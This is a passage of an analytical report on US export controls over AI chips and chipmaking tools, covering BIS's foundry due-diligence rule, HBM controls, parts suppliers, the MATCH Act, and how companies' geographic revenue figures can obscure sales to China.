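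The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that government officials put the number of dies at more than 2 million, but Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million that matched Sophgo's design. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 3 million would be enough for about 1.5 million processors if none failed in packaging. Each 910C has roughly four-fifths the speed of an H100, so this one customer's orders are comparable in computing power to Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI chips smuggled into China through 2025.

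Heim argued that TSMC should not have made the chip for a company headquartered in China, because the design was plainly for AI and the risk of diversion was high. BIS had also warned foundries in October 2023 to treat a chip as suspicious if it had both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors, the switches that do a chip's calculations.

*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the rule BIS issued after the case, gives TSMC a partial defence. BIS acknowledged that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits, that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that the file may not reveal the chip's performance anyway. But a foundry always knows the die's size, the process used and how many dies the customer orders. Those facts could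 have prompted TSMC to ask more about Sophgo's buyers.

TSMC said in its annual report for 2024 that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about who uses products containing its chips and how, which makes it harder to prevent business partners or others from diverting them. That is a fair account of its position after delivery, but TSMC is much better placed than a distributor to judge what a chip is.

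Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion* (Carlson and Huneke, 2025) notes that BIS can impose penalties of up to twice the value of the transactions. Under that limit, a $1 billion penalty would require at least $500 million in sales, or about $170 for each of 3 million dies. No penalty or settlement appears to have followed by early December 2026. BIS had added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List in January 2025, alongside the new rule for foundries.

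### A test based on what the factory can measure

Before the January 2025 rule, a foundry had to decide whether a chip exceeded BIS's performance limits, often using specifications from the customer. Now a foundry or packager must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres, unless a party BIS trusts provides evidence that it is not.

The test uses two facts that are hard for a customer to fake. The first is the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology, which the foundry chooses and runs itself. The second is the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry and the packager can work out together. Under the January 2025 rule, they go through these steps:

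1. **Check the process.** The presumption applies to logic chips, which process data, if the foundry makes them at the 16/14-nanometre node or a more advanced one. It also applies to any logic chip with "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Older types of chip are outside the test.
2. **Check the designer.** If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorized", the presumption no longer applies.
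3. **Check the packager.** For any other designer, either the foundry must package the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, or an OSAT that BIS has approved must do so. An OSAT is a company that packages and tests chips for others.
4. **Count the transistors and look for HBM.** The packager must attest that the finished package is below the limit for its type. If it is, the presumption no longer applies.
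5. **Otherwise, treat the chip as controlled.** The seller needs a licence wherever the rules require one for a data-centre AI chip.

The transistor count is an estimate based on the die's area:

Estimated transistors in a die = transistors the process can fit per square millimetre × area of the die in square millimetres

The transistor count for a package is the sum of the counts for its dies. The formula uses the most transistors the process can fit on each die, so a die with a lot of empty space counts the same as a full one of the same size. This may overstate the count for some harmless chips, but a designer cannot lower it by claiming to have used fewer transistors.

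BIS set these limits in January 2025, with a gradual increase for chips without HBM:

| Year of shipment | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS's explanation of the rule does not give a limit for 2028. For comparison, Nvidia's 2020 A100 accelerator has about 54 billion transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion.

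A chip that passes step 2 is still subject to export controls. Nvidia is an approved designer, but its best accelerators still need a licence for China. Approval lets the foundry rely on Nvidia's own account of a chip's performance. The presumption does not cover most finished computers, so it mainly affects chips that a foundry sends to a designer or packager.

### One chip from an unknown designer

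Suppose a Malaysian start-up that is neither approved nor authorized wants a 7-nanometre chip for traffic cameras. The foundry's process fits 90 million transistors per square millimetre, and the die covers 200 square millimetres, so the chip has an estimated 18 billion transistors.

Under the January 2025 rule, the result would depend on what happened to the die next:

| What the start-up orders | Estimated count | Does the presumption still apply? |
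|---|---|---|
| One die, packaged by the foundry in Taiwan | 18 billion | No |
| One die with HBM, packaged by an approved OSAT | 18 billion | No |
| Two dies in one package, without HBM | 36 billion | Yes in 2026 and 2027, but not from 2029 |
| One die, packaged by an OSAT that BIS has not approved | Nobody BIS trusts can confirm it | Yes |

The last two rows show why BIS included packagers. A customer could order a die just below the limit and hire another company to combine several of them into one powerful processor. A foundry that checked only the die it made would miss this.

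The test would probably have stopped Sophgo's orders. Its dies came from a process covered by step 1, and a Chinese designer cannot be approved or authorized. So Sophgo would have needed a trusted packager to attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors, which would have been difficult for a processor in the class of the Ascend 910B.

### Which designers and packagers BIS trusts

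BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and MediaTek, and 24 packagers (OSATs), including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. Other companies can apply to a committee of several government departments, which considers their ownership, export-control record and ability to prevent diversion. A company cannot join either list if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

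"Authorized" status began as a temporary route for designers that BIS had not yet vetted. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, made up mostly of US allies. It must not be located in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent, and it must agree to supply the foundry with information for BIS.

The foundry reports to BIS every quarter on the controlled or presumed-controlled chips it makes for authorized designers. Each report includes:

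- the designer's name, address and contact person
- the product names, any known model numbers and the quantities sold
- a completed know-your-customer (KYC) form

The form has questions about whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it or anyone else in the deal is on a US restricted list, and whether there are other warning signs. These include a freight forwarder named as the final destination and a customer who appears to be paying too much. If a "yes" remains unexplained, the foundry must investigate before it goes ahead. The reports would let BIS notice, for example, that an unfamiliar designer had suddenly ordered 200,000 large dies.

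Approved designers are exempt from this quarterly reporting. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few companies can make such advanced chips, and they work with a much larger number of designers and packagers.

BIS had planned to end automatic authorization on 13 April 2026. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. After that date, a designer is authorized only if it has applied for approval, and the status lasts 180 days. A company that applies on 31 December could remain authorized until 29 June 2027.

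The extension also gives front companies more time to exploit the rule's weakest point. A firm registered in Taiwan or Japan could pass as an authorized designer if the foundry failed to find its hidden Chinese owner. Such a firm must eventually apply to BIS, but until the end of 2026 the foundry's own checks are the main obstacle.

### Fewer ways to overcome the presumption

The January 2025 rule still let some Chinese designers use advanced foundries if a trusted packager confirmed that their chips were below the limits. The November 2026 rule narrows that option. BIS says it gives designers located where AI chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

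The same rule also added Malaysia to the countries for which a licence is required, so the Malaysian start-up may now need one even if its chip has 18 billion transistors and the packager reports the count honestly.

TSMC responded quickly and ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a licence, according to two people quoted in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but not with HBM or advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process before the rule took effect. Reuters could not verify how those arrangements worked.

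TSMC's staff must also look more closely at each customer's locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes. The checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia. A similar review of Sophgo might have revealed where its dies were going. A shareholder search alone would not have, because Huawei could buy from Sophgo without owning it.

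Samsung has paused some shipments as well. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) relays a Financial Times report naming Baidu's AI chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as Samsung's Chinese customers. The pause does not cover everything Samsung makes for them, and its size is unknown.

The new rule affects phone chips because many use the same advanced processes as AI chips. Designers could previously avoid the licence requirement by showing that a chip was not for AI, but the new rule limits that option. An industry source quoted by 박 expects the US government to approve most consumer phone chips, but warns that waiting for licences could still disrupt production. Television and car chips are also at risk, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026).

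### Memory inside the package

HBM raises a similar problem because a packager can build a controlled component into a product with a different classification. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added separate controls on HBM, and companies had to comply from 31 December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs identifies the new control-list entry as 3A090.c. The controls also cover HBM made in South Korea, because its makers use American technology.

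The entry depends on how much data the memory can move for its size:

Memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

BIS controls memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that moves 400 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimetres has a density of about 3.6, so it is controlled.

Once a packager joins the memory to a processor, BIS generally classifies the whole package by the processor, as long as processing is its main function. This makes little difference for an Nvidia accelerator, since the package is a controlled AI chip. But if the processor is weak, controlled memory can end up in a package that is not controlled as an AI chip.

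SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in April 2025 that Chinese buyers were using this gap. By its account, Samsung memory went through a Taiwanese distributor to a Taiwanese design company, which had a packager attach it to a cheap 16-nanometre die. The packager used solder so weak that the Chinese recipient could easily remove the memory and use it in another processor.

A transistor count does little to stop an order that pairs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a small, cheap die, since the die would have well under 30 billion transistors. The pairing itself is a better clue, because few honest customers would buy expensive memory for a processor too slow to use it. The packager would see the whole design, though the memory maker might not. TSMC's new ban on HBM for affected Chinese designers would stop such an order at TSMC, even if the die used an older process.

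It is unclear how much memory Huawei obtained this way. SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks before the controls began, which would be enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks per processor. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the 910C. Taking a processor apart can show who made the memory, but not which intermediary sold it or whether the sale came before the controls.

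### Are foundries easier to police than resellers?

Foundries are well placed to check for export-control violations in several ways. Very few companies can make 7-nanometre chips in large numbers, and each has far more to lose from a violation than a small reseller. A foundry also has direct evidence of what it is selling, because a customer cannot hide the size of a die from the factory that makes it. Inspectors further down the supply chain have weaker evidence, and replica servers might fool someone checking a warehouse.

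Foundry checks can catch a chip made for a hidden designer, but most of the smuggling described in US court cases involved genuine Nvidia chips. TSMC could check those orders perfectly and find nothing wrong, because Nvidia designed the chips and the diversion happened after server makers had sold them. Governments therefore still need some way to check resellers.

A tighter rule at foreign foundries also gives Chinese designers more reason to use foundries in China. BIS tries to limit those foundries through separate controls on chipmaking equipment. Losing access to TSMC is a serious setback for a Chinese designer now, but it will matter less if Chinese foundries can make enough comparable chips.

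The new checks are also likely to be hardest on small designers outside China. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the November rule sharply cut the fast route through approved OSATs for designers in third countries, to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies there. Genuine start-ups there lose the route too. Faisal (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* that TSMC has paused shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it reviews compliance.

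Large companies have an advantage in seeking approval. BIS considers whether an applicant has a long history of buying advanced chips and complying with export controls, and a start-up may have neither. A new company can qualify if it has credible plans to design chips, and a refusal does not trigger a new licence requirement. But a start-up may still have to disclose its owners and customers to a foundry that also works for its competitors.

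BIS expects the paperwork to be light. It estimated that the 2026 extension would bring 75 more requests, taking 38 hours in total, or about half an hour each. It separately estimated 385 hours for 20 more approved designers, or about 19 hours each. Those figures seem low for a company that has to document its ownership and record-keeping, and they leave out the effect of waiting for BIS to review a chip. The wait could hurt a start-up with only one chip to sell more than it would hurt Apple, which can sell other products in the meantime.

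## How far do controls reach the makers of parts for chipmaking tools?

A Chinese chip designer that loses access to TSMC can turn to a foundry in China, but many of the best machines for that foundry are foreign. Five toolmakers supply 80% to 85% of the world market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, or 39% of the five companies' revenue, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

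China also has its own toolmakers, which hope to replace the five. They buy some of their pumps, valves and power supplies from the same firms that supply Lam or ASML.

### The tiers behind one machine

A plasma etcher carves patterns into a wafer with electrically charged gas inside a vacuum chamber. Lam designs and assembles etchers but buys many of the parts. Toolmakers often get half or more of their components from other firms, according to the House committee.

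| Tier upstream of the toolmaker | Typical products |
|---|---|
| Tier 1: subsystem makers | Vacuum pumps, gas-delivery units, radio-frequency power generators, electrostatic chucks that hold the wafer flat |
| Tier 2: component makers | Valves, pressure gauges, motors, circuit boards |
| Tier 3: suppliers of basic parts and materials | Seals, bearings, machined steel, ordinary chips |

Some subsystems are as specialised as the chipmaking tools they go into. The German company Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and ASML has told investors that it could hardly stay in business without them. A government that wanted to control those optics would have to deal with only one company.

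A vacuum valve is much harder to control. The same model can go into an etcher, a university laboratory or a machine that coats spectacle lenses. Its maker may sell thousands a year through distributors, and an order for 50 includes a part number and a delivery address but not the machine the valves are for.

Most ordinary valves are also not on BIS's control list. BIS lists some corrosion-resistant valves and pumps because they could be used in a chemical-weapons plant. Its main entry for chipmaking machines also includes "specially designed" components, but a part generally does not count as specially designed if an equivalent part is already used in an unlisted product. So a valve that also fits a lens-coating machine will usually be unlisted, and its maker can ship it to most Chinese buyers without a licence.

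### Which rules cover a part?

BIS fills some of this gap with controls that depend on the use or the user.

| Who will use the part | Parts covered | When the seller needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A plant in China that makes advanced chips | Any part subject to the EAR, even an unlisted one | The seller knows the plant will use it to make chips |
| A Chinese toolmaker | Parts on BIS's control list | The seller knows the toolmaker will use it to develop or make listed chipmaking equipment |
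| A company on the Entity List | Usually any part subject to the EAR | The company is the buyer, an intermediary or the user |
| A specially marked company on the Entity List | Also certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment and its specially designed parts | The company takes part in the sale, or has ordered something that will contain the item |

The controls on advanced plants and Chinese toolmakers are in section 744.23 of the EAR. For processors, "advanced" means the 16/14-nanometre node or better, and memory chips have their own thresholds.

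An unlisted American valve needs a licence if it is going to an advanced chip plant, but generally not if it is going to a Chinese toolmaker that is not on the Entity List. The toolmaker may then build the valve into an etcher and sell the etcher to that same plant. The valve maker would probably not be breaking the rules as long as it did not know where the etcher was going.

The last row of the table comes from the equipment rules that BIS issued in December 2024. Before then, toolmakers could avoid some controls by manufacturing abroad. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), described an etching chamber that Lam could not send from its American factories to an advanced Chinese plant. Lam could lawfully sell the same chamber from Malaysia if no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. Component suppliers, such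 as California's Ultra Clean, were also moving work offshore.

BIS responded with two foreign direct product rules. One covers the most advanced foreign-made tools bound for anywhere in China. The other covers a wider range of equipment bound for particular companies, which BIS marks on the Entity List with "footnote 5". Either rule can apply to a machine even if only one of its chips was made with US technology. Since almost every complex machine contains such a chip, the House committee thinks BIS can easily claim jurisdiction over foreign tools.

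BIS exempted 33 countries, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption depends on where the equipment comes from, not who owns the factory, so the rules cover tools that Dutch and Japanese companies make at subsidiaries in Malaysia or Korea.

### What a supplier abroad has to find out

Suppose a footnote 5 company runs an advanced plant in China and wants a vacuum pump. The pumps below contain less than 25% controlled US content, apart from the American one:

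| Where the pump comes from | Standard, unlisted pump | Pump specially designed for a controlled etcher |
|---|---|---|
| United States | US licence needed | US licence needed |
| Germany or Japan | Usually no US licence | Usually no US licence |
| Malaysia | Usually no US licence | US licence needed if the pump contains a chip made with US technology |

The German or Japanese maker still has to follow its own country's export law. It would also need a US licence to resell an American-made pump to the same plant, because the exemption does not cover American goods.

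The Malaysian maker has the most to find out. It must establish whether its engineers designed the pump for a listed machine, which chips are in the controller, and whether a footnote 5 company has any role in the deal. If it sells to a Korean firm that builds pumps into larger subsystems, it must also find out who ordered the subsystem, which the Korean firm may regard as a trade secret.

A supplier to a Chinese chip plant should also ask what the plant makes. A seller of listed chipmaking equipment or parts that are subject to the EAR needs a licence if it knows that the plant makes advanced chips, or if it does not know whether the plant does. The second condition does not apply to unlisted parts, so a valve maker has less reason to ask.

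### The Korean route to SMIC

On 11 February 2026 Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over exports to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry. BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. After the listing, Applied made equipment in Massachusetts and shipped it to the South Korean subsidiary, which sent it on to SMIC, according to earlier Reuters reporting that Freifeld and Ward summarise.

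Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports that the case covered 56 reexports worth about $126 million. The penalty, twice that amount, was the legal maximum and the second-highest in BIS's history. Applied must also conduct two internal audits of its export compliance.

The Korean subsidiary assembled and integrated the machines, but they were still subject to US rules. *(Don't Be) Too Clever by Half* (2026), an analysis of the case by the consultancy BRG, advises companies to find out where production of a sensitive item begins, not just where final assembly takes place.

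Applied might have been able to make some of these sales lawfully. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker, which the House committee does not name, applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were still pending or came back without a decision. A listing was therefore not a complete ban, and skipping the application was a large risk. The committee thinks the approved items were very likely not the most advanced, so these approvals do not establish that BIS would have approved Applied's machines.

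Parts suppliers can make the same mistake one tier up by looking only at their immediate customer. If an American firm ships power generators to a Korean company that it knows is building machines for SMIC, the Korean address may give the American firm little protection.

### One plant restricted and the next one not

An exporter may need a licence to ship a pump to one Chinese factory but not to the factory next door. Patel and colleagues described two SMIC plants joined by a covered bridge, with an automatic track that can carry wafers between them. One plant was on the Entity List. The other said it made only older chips, so it could import most foreign tools. They also found that Pengjin, a start-up not on the Entity List, was building a factory across the street from PXW, a company on the list that makes advanced chips.

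In December 2024 BIS added several more factories linked to Huawei to the Entity List, which closed some of these gaps, but purchases had already shifted by then. Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under US restrictions fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to all companies that the United States had restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The House committee suggests that newer companies had taken over the role of the restricted ones. It does not accuse Lam of breaking the law, and the sales may have been legal when Lam made them.

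The controls on ASML's NXT:1980i, an older lithography machine, have the same weakness. The machine can help make 7-nanometre chips, though inefficiently, but the restrictions covered only certain advanced plants. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, supposedly for factories making older chips.

Whether a sale is legal therefore often depends on the delivery address, which is weak evidence of where the item will be used. Patel and colleagues say that buyers can have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them into any factory later. A lithography machine is hard to move without experts, and the toolmaker's engineers will probably see it again when they service it. Valve companies don't send anyone to check on their valves, so a plant manager can keep spares in one building and send them across the road as needed.

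The House committee recommends that BIS require toolmakers to sell only to final users, inspect the factories regularly and put location tracking in suitable equipment. These measures could work for a $40 million machine, but tracking would make little sense for a $400 valve.

### Where Dutch and Japanese rules differ

The Netherlands and Japan control many of the same advanced machines as the United States. Japan introduced controls on 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Dutch government restricted exports of three advanced ASML machines to China late that year, according to The Next Web. The three countries differ more in how they treat particular buyers. The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict some tools for some users, but neither has matched the broad US limits on supplying and servicing companies on the Entity List.

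The effect is visible in sales to Chinese companies that the US government had already restricted at the time:

| Toolmakers | Sales to restricted Chinese companies in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together | $786 million |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion |
| ASML | $2.98 billion |

The American companies' total had fallen by 56% since 2022, while the foreign companies' sales had more than tripled as a share of their revenue. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied and Lam, so it may have taken some of their business. ASML is much less likely to have done so, because none of the three American companies makes a rival to its main product.

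### Proposals to control the parts themselves

The House committee wants BIS to restrict exports to China of components important for making chipmaking tools. BIS would ask the industry which components matter, let companies answer confidentially, and update the list every year. The committee also wants to control parts and supplies used in chip plants, including those that make older chips.

The committee's main argument is that controlling only finished machines helps Chinese toolmakers, because they can buy foreign parts to build replacements. Without those parts, they would have to develop an etcher and its pumps, valves and power supplies at the same time. It also argues that China already spends as much as its toolmakers can absorb, so stricter controls would not make China try much harder.

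The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, proposed in April to control important chipmaking machines "and components therefor". The bill as introduced gave allies 150 days to adopt comparable controls, after which the US government would impose its own on goods from those countries. It also named 15 Chinese companies, including the toolmakers NAURA and AMEC, as warranting comprehensive controls.

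A revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is more specific about parts. It directs agencies to consider electrostatic chucks, deep-ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers, and certain power generators and the networks that connect them to the chamber. It allows 240 days for diplomacy, although in November *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, again described a 150-day period.

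Both texts would also let the government use components as leverage over allied toolmakers. If an ally refused to restrict a machine, BIS could limit how the machine's maker used essential parts already under US jurisdiction. For example, ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for ASML's lithography machines. A US rule could allow ASML to install them in machines for Taiwan but not for China.

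A later amendment narrowed the bill's China-wide ban on finished machines to immersion lithography tools, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion with the MATCH* reports. The Senate sponsors' version also covers every plant run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act to Level*. The delivery address would then matter less, because these companies would have no unrestricted plant where they could receive a pump, but the bill would not stop deliveries to an apparently independent company nearby.

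On 8 December 2026 congressional negotiators released an annual defence bill that includes the MATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

### Would Chinese buyers go elsewhere?

Toolmakers argue that if the United States restricts its own companies, foreign rivals will take the sales and China will get the equipment anyway. Tokyo Electron's sales figures give this argument some support. The House committee instead concludes from the same figures that allies should face the same limits.

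The allies object to Washington setting those limits for them. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported Dutch opposition to the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Zeiss warned that the measures could disrupt chip supply chains worldwide. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said European controls were effective, with "no leakage". He may be right that companies are obeying European law, but the American complaint is mostly about sales that European law permits.

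China may reduce its foreign purchases whatever the United States does. The Next Web reports that the Chinese government requires chipmakers to buy half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, which threatens an estimated $18 billion a year in American sales. That weakens the claim that export controls drive customers away. It also makes parts more important, because Chinese toolmakers with more orders will need more pumps and valves, and some will come from abroad unless governments block the sales.

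Patel and colleagues sensibly suggest letting Western companies compete in equipment that Chinese firms can soon make themselves, while the United States and its allies jointly restrict what is harder to replace. For parts, this would mean restricting Zeiss-quality optics and specialised light sources. A ban on ordinary valves would burden thousands of lawful sales, and a Chinese toolmaker could probably find another supplier. The list in the revised MATCH Act is closer to this approach than the House committee's proposal to cover any component useful in making advanced or moderately old chips.

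## What does a buyer's location reveal about a firm's exposure?

Export rules often depend on the delivery address, but a sale involves several other addresses, which may be in different countries. Listed companies publish their sales by country, and investors, journalists and officials use these figures to judge a company's exposure to China, meaning how much of its revenue comes from there and how many of its products may end up there. The figures can show different things depending on which address the company used to assign each sale to a country.

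### Five locations for one sale

Suppose a server maker sells 100 AI servers to Orchid Cloud, an invented cloud provider. Orchid has its headquarters in Singapore, a parent company in Shenzhen and a finance office in Dublin that pays its bills. The seller ships the servers to an integrator in Penang, Malaysia, which assembles them into racks and sends them to Orchid's data centre near Bangkok.

| Location | In the example | Who has the information | What it can answer |
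|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice address | Dublin | The seller's accounts department | Who will pay, and from where? |
| Buyer's headquarters | Singapore | The seller's customer records, company registers | Which company is buying? |
| Ultimate parent | Shenzhen | The buyer, and ownership databases if their records are right | Who controls the buyer? |
| Shipping address | Penang | The seller, the freight company, customs | Where did the goods go first? |
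| Place of use | Near Bangkok | The data-centre operator | Where is the computing power? |

A company could truthfully report this sale under Ireland, Singapore, China, Malaysia or Thailand. The seller needs the invoice address to get paid, but it may never learn where the hardware is used, especially if a distributor placed the order. The invoice address also matters least to whether the sale needs a licence, because BIS's rules for advanced chips depend mainly on the destination, the use, and the headquarters of the buyer and its parent.

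### How chip companies choose a location

Accounting rules let a company choose how to assign revenue to countries, but it must disclose the method. The US standard, Topic 280 of the Accounting Standards Codification, requires a listed company to report one figure for revenue from its home country and another for revenue from all foreign countries. It must also report revenue from any individual foreign country where the amount is material, meaning large enough to matter to investors, but the standard sets no percentage. The international standard, IFRS 8, has much the same requirements.

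Applied Materials, the American toolmaker, assigns each sale to the country of the plant that receives the equipment. An etcher it ships to Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an counts as a sale to China, although the buyer is Korean. TSMC mostly uses the country where the customer has its headquarters, so a processor it makes for Apple counts as a sale to North America, even if the chip goes to a packager in Taiwan and then into a phone assembled in India.

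Applied's method is good for measuring how much equipment enters China, because chipmaking machines are hard to move after installation. But it overstates sales to Chinese companies. TSMC's method shows whose orders it fills. It would put Sophgo's orders under China, but it would not show that the dies were going to Huawei. If a Chinese company ordered through a front company in Taiwan, TSMC's figures would show a Taiwanese customer.

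A reader cannot simply add up different companies' regional sales figures along the supply chain. When Applied sells TSMC a machine for a plant in Taiwan, Applied counts the sale as Taiwanese. When TSMC uses the machine to make a chip for Nvidia, TSMC counts that sale as North American. When Nvidia sells the chip to Hon Hai, Nvidia counts the sale as Taiwanese, even if Hon Hai's server ends up in Malaysia.

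### Nvidia's change of method

Nvidia assigned revenue to locations by invoice address until the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025, when it switched to the customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years. The table shows both versions for fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025 and had total revenue of $130.5 billion. The headquarters figures come from Nvidia. The invoice figures come from Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Revenue by Geography* (2026), except the US figure, which is total revenue minus the other rows.

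| | By invoice address | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion (46.9%) | $77.5 billion (59.4%) |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion (15.8%) | $23.6 billion (18.1%) |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion (13.1%) | $25.0 billion (19.2%) |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion (18.1%) | Not listed separately |
| Other | $7.9 billion (6.0%) | $4.4 billion (3.3%) |

China's figure rose by $7.9 billion, so companies headquartered in China or Hong Kong must have bought at least that much through invoice addresses elsewhere. A compliance officer who looked only at invoices would have missed almost a third of Nvidia's sales to these companies. The sales may have been lawful, because Nvidia could still sell Chinese companies gaming cards and the H20, an accelerator it had designed to stay within the US limits.

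Singapore no longer has its own row because few of the companies invoiced there are headquartered there. Under the new method, Singapore and the other countries in the last row total only $4.4 billion, so at least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion invoiced to Singapore must have gone to companies headquartered in the United States, Taiwan or China. The two columns do not show how Singapore's share divides among those three.

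The choice of method also changes the trend. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 16.9% in fiscal 2024 to 13.1% in fiscal 2025 when measured by invoice address. When measured by headquarters, it fell only from 20.2% to 19.2%, while the dollar amount doubled. Data services can add to the confusion by joining the two series, which makes a change of method look like a change in sales. Stock Analysis, for example, lists $33.2 billion for Singapore in the twelve months to July 2025 and nothing three months later.

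In fiscal 2026 Nvidia's sales to companies headquartered in China fell to $19.7 billion. That was 9.1% of revenue, down from 19.2% the year before on the same measure. The drop fits the US government's effective ban on H20 sales to China in April 2025. The government granted some licences that August, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20 sales under them. The rest of the $19.7 billion presumably includes H20s sold before the ban, gaming cards and other products, but Nvidia's geographic table does not separate them.

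### What a customer's headquarters can conceal

Many of Nvidia's Taiwanese customers build servers for someone else. Nvidia made $42.3 billion in sales to Taiwan-headquartered customers in fiscal 2026 and estimates that 76% of the data-centre part was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. The other 24%, which could be as much as $10.2 billion, was for end customers in countries Nvidia does not list. The estimate also goes by where companies are based, and an American cloud company may install its servers in Malaysia.

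Nvidia gives no similar estimate for its American customers, although they account for $149.6 billion, or 69% of revenue. They include server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, which sell worldwide. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China in April and May 2025. Nvidia would most likely have recorded the chips in them as sales to the United States. Even counted at the full price of the servers, those chips would make up about 0.3% of the American total, too little for anyone to spot in the table.

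A company's headquarters may also reveal little about its owners or history. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in the Super Micro case, began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company, 7Road, five months after the first US chip controls. Thairath reports that 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. In November 2023 that company sold Megaspeed to a shell company owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong. Four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

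By then Megaspeed had a Singaporean headquarters and, on paper, a Singaporean owner. It held only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 but spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China. Whatever investigators conclude about its ownership, the gap between its cash and its orders was a better reason for questions than its address.

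Reporting by shipping address would create different gaps. Nvidia's licence to sell H200s to certain Chinese customers requires the chips to pass an inspection in the United States first. Their first shipping address could therefore be in the United States, even though the buyer is Chinese and the chips will be used in China.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue from AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises was $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer. Many of these buyers are younger and less familiar than the big cloud companies, so knowing where they use their chips would be especially helpful.

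Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter and assumed that none would come from data-centre computing products in China. That assumption covers only sales that Nvidia expects to record as Chinese, so it would be just as accurate if smugglers were buying chips for China from a reseller in Kuala Lumpur.

### Did Singapore's share show smuggling?

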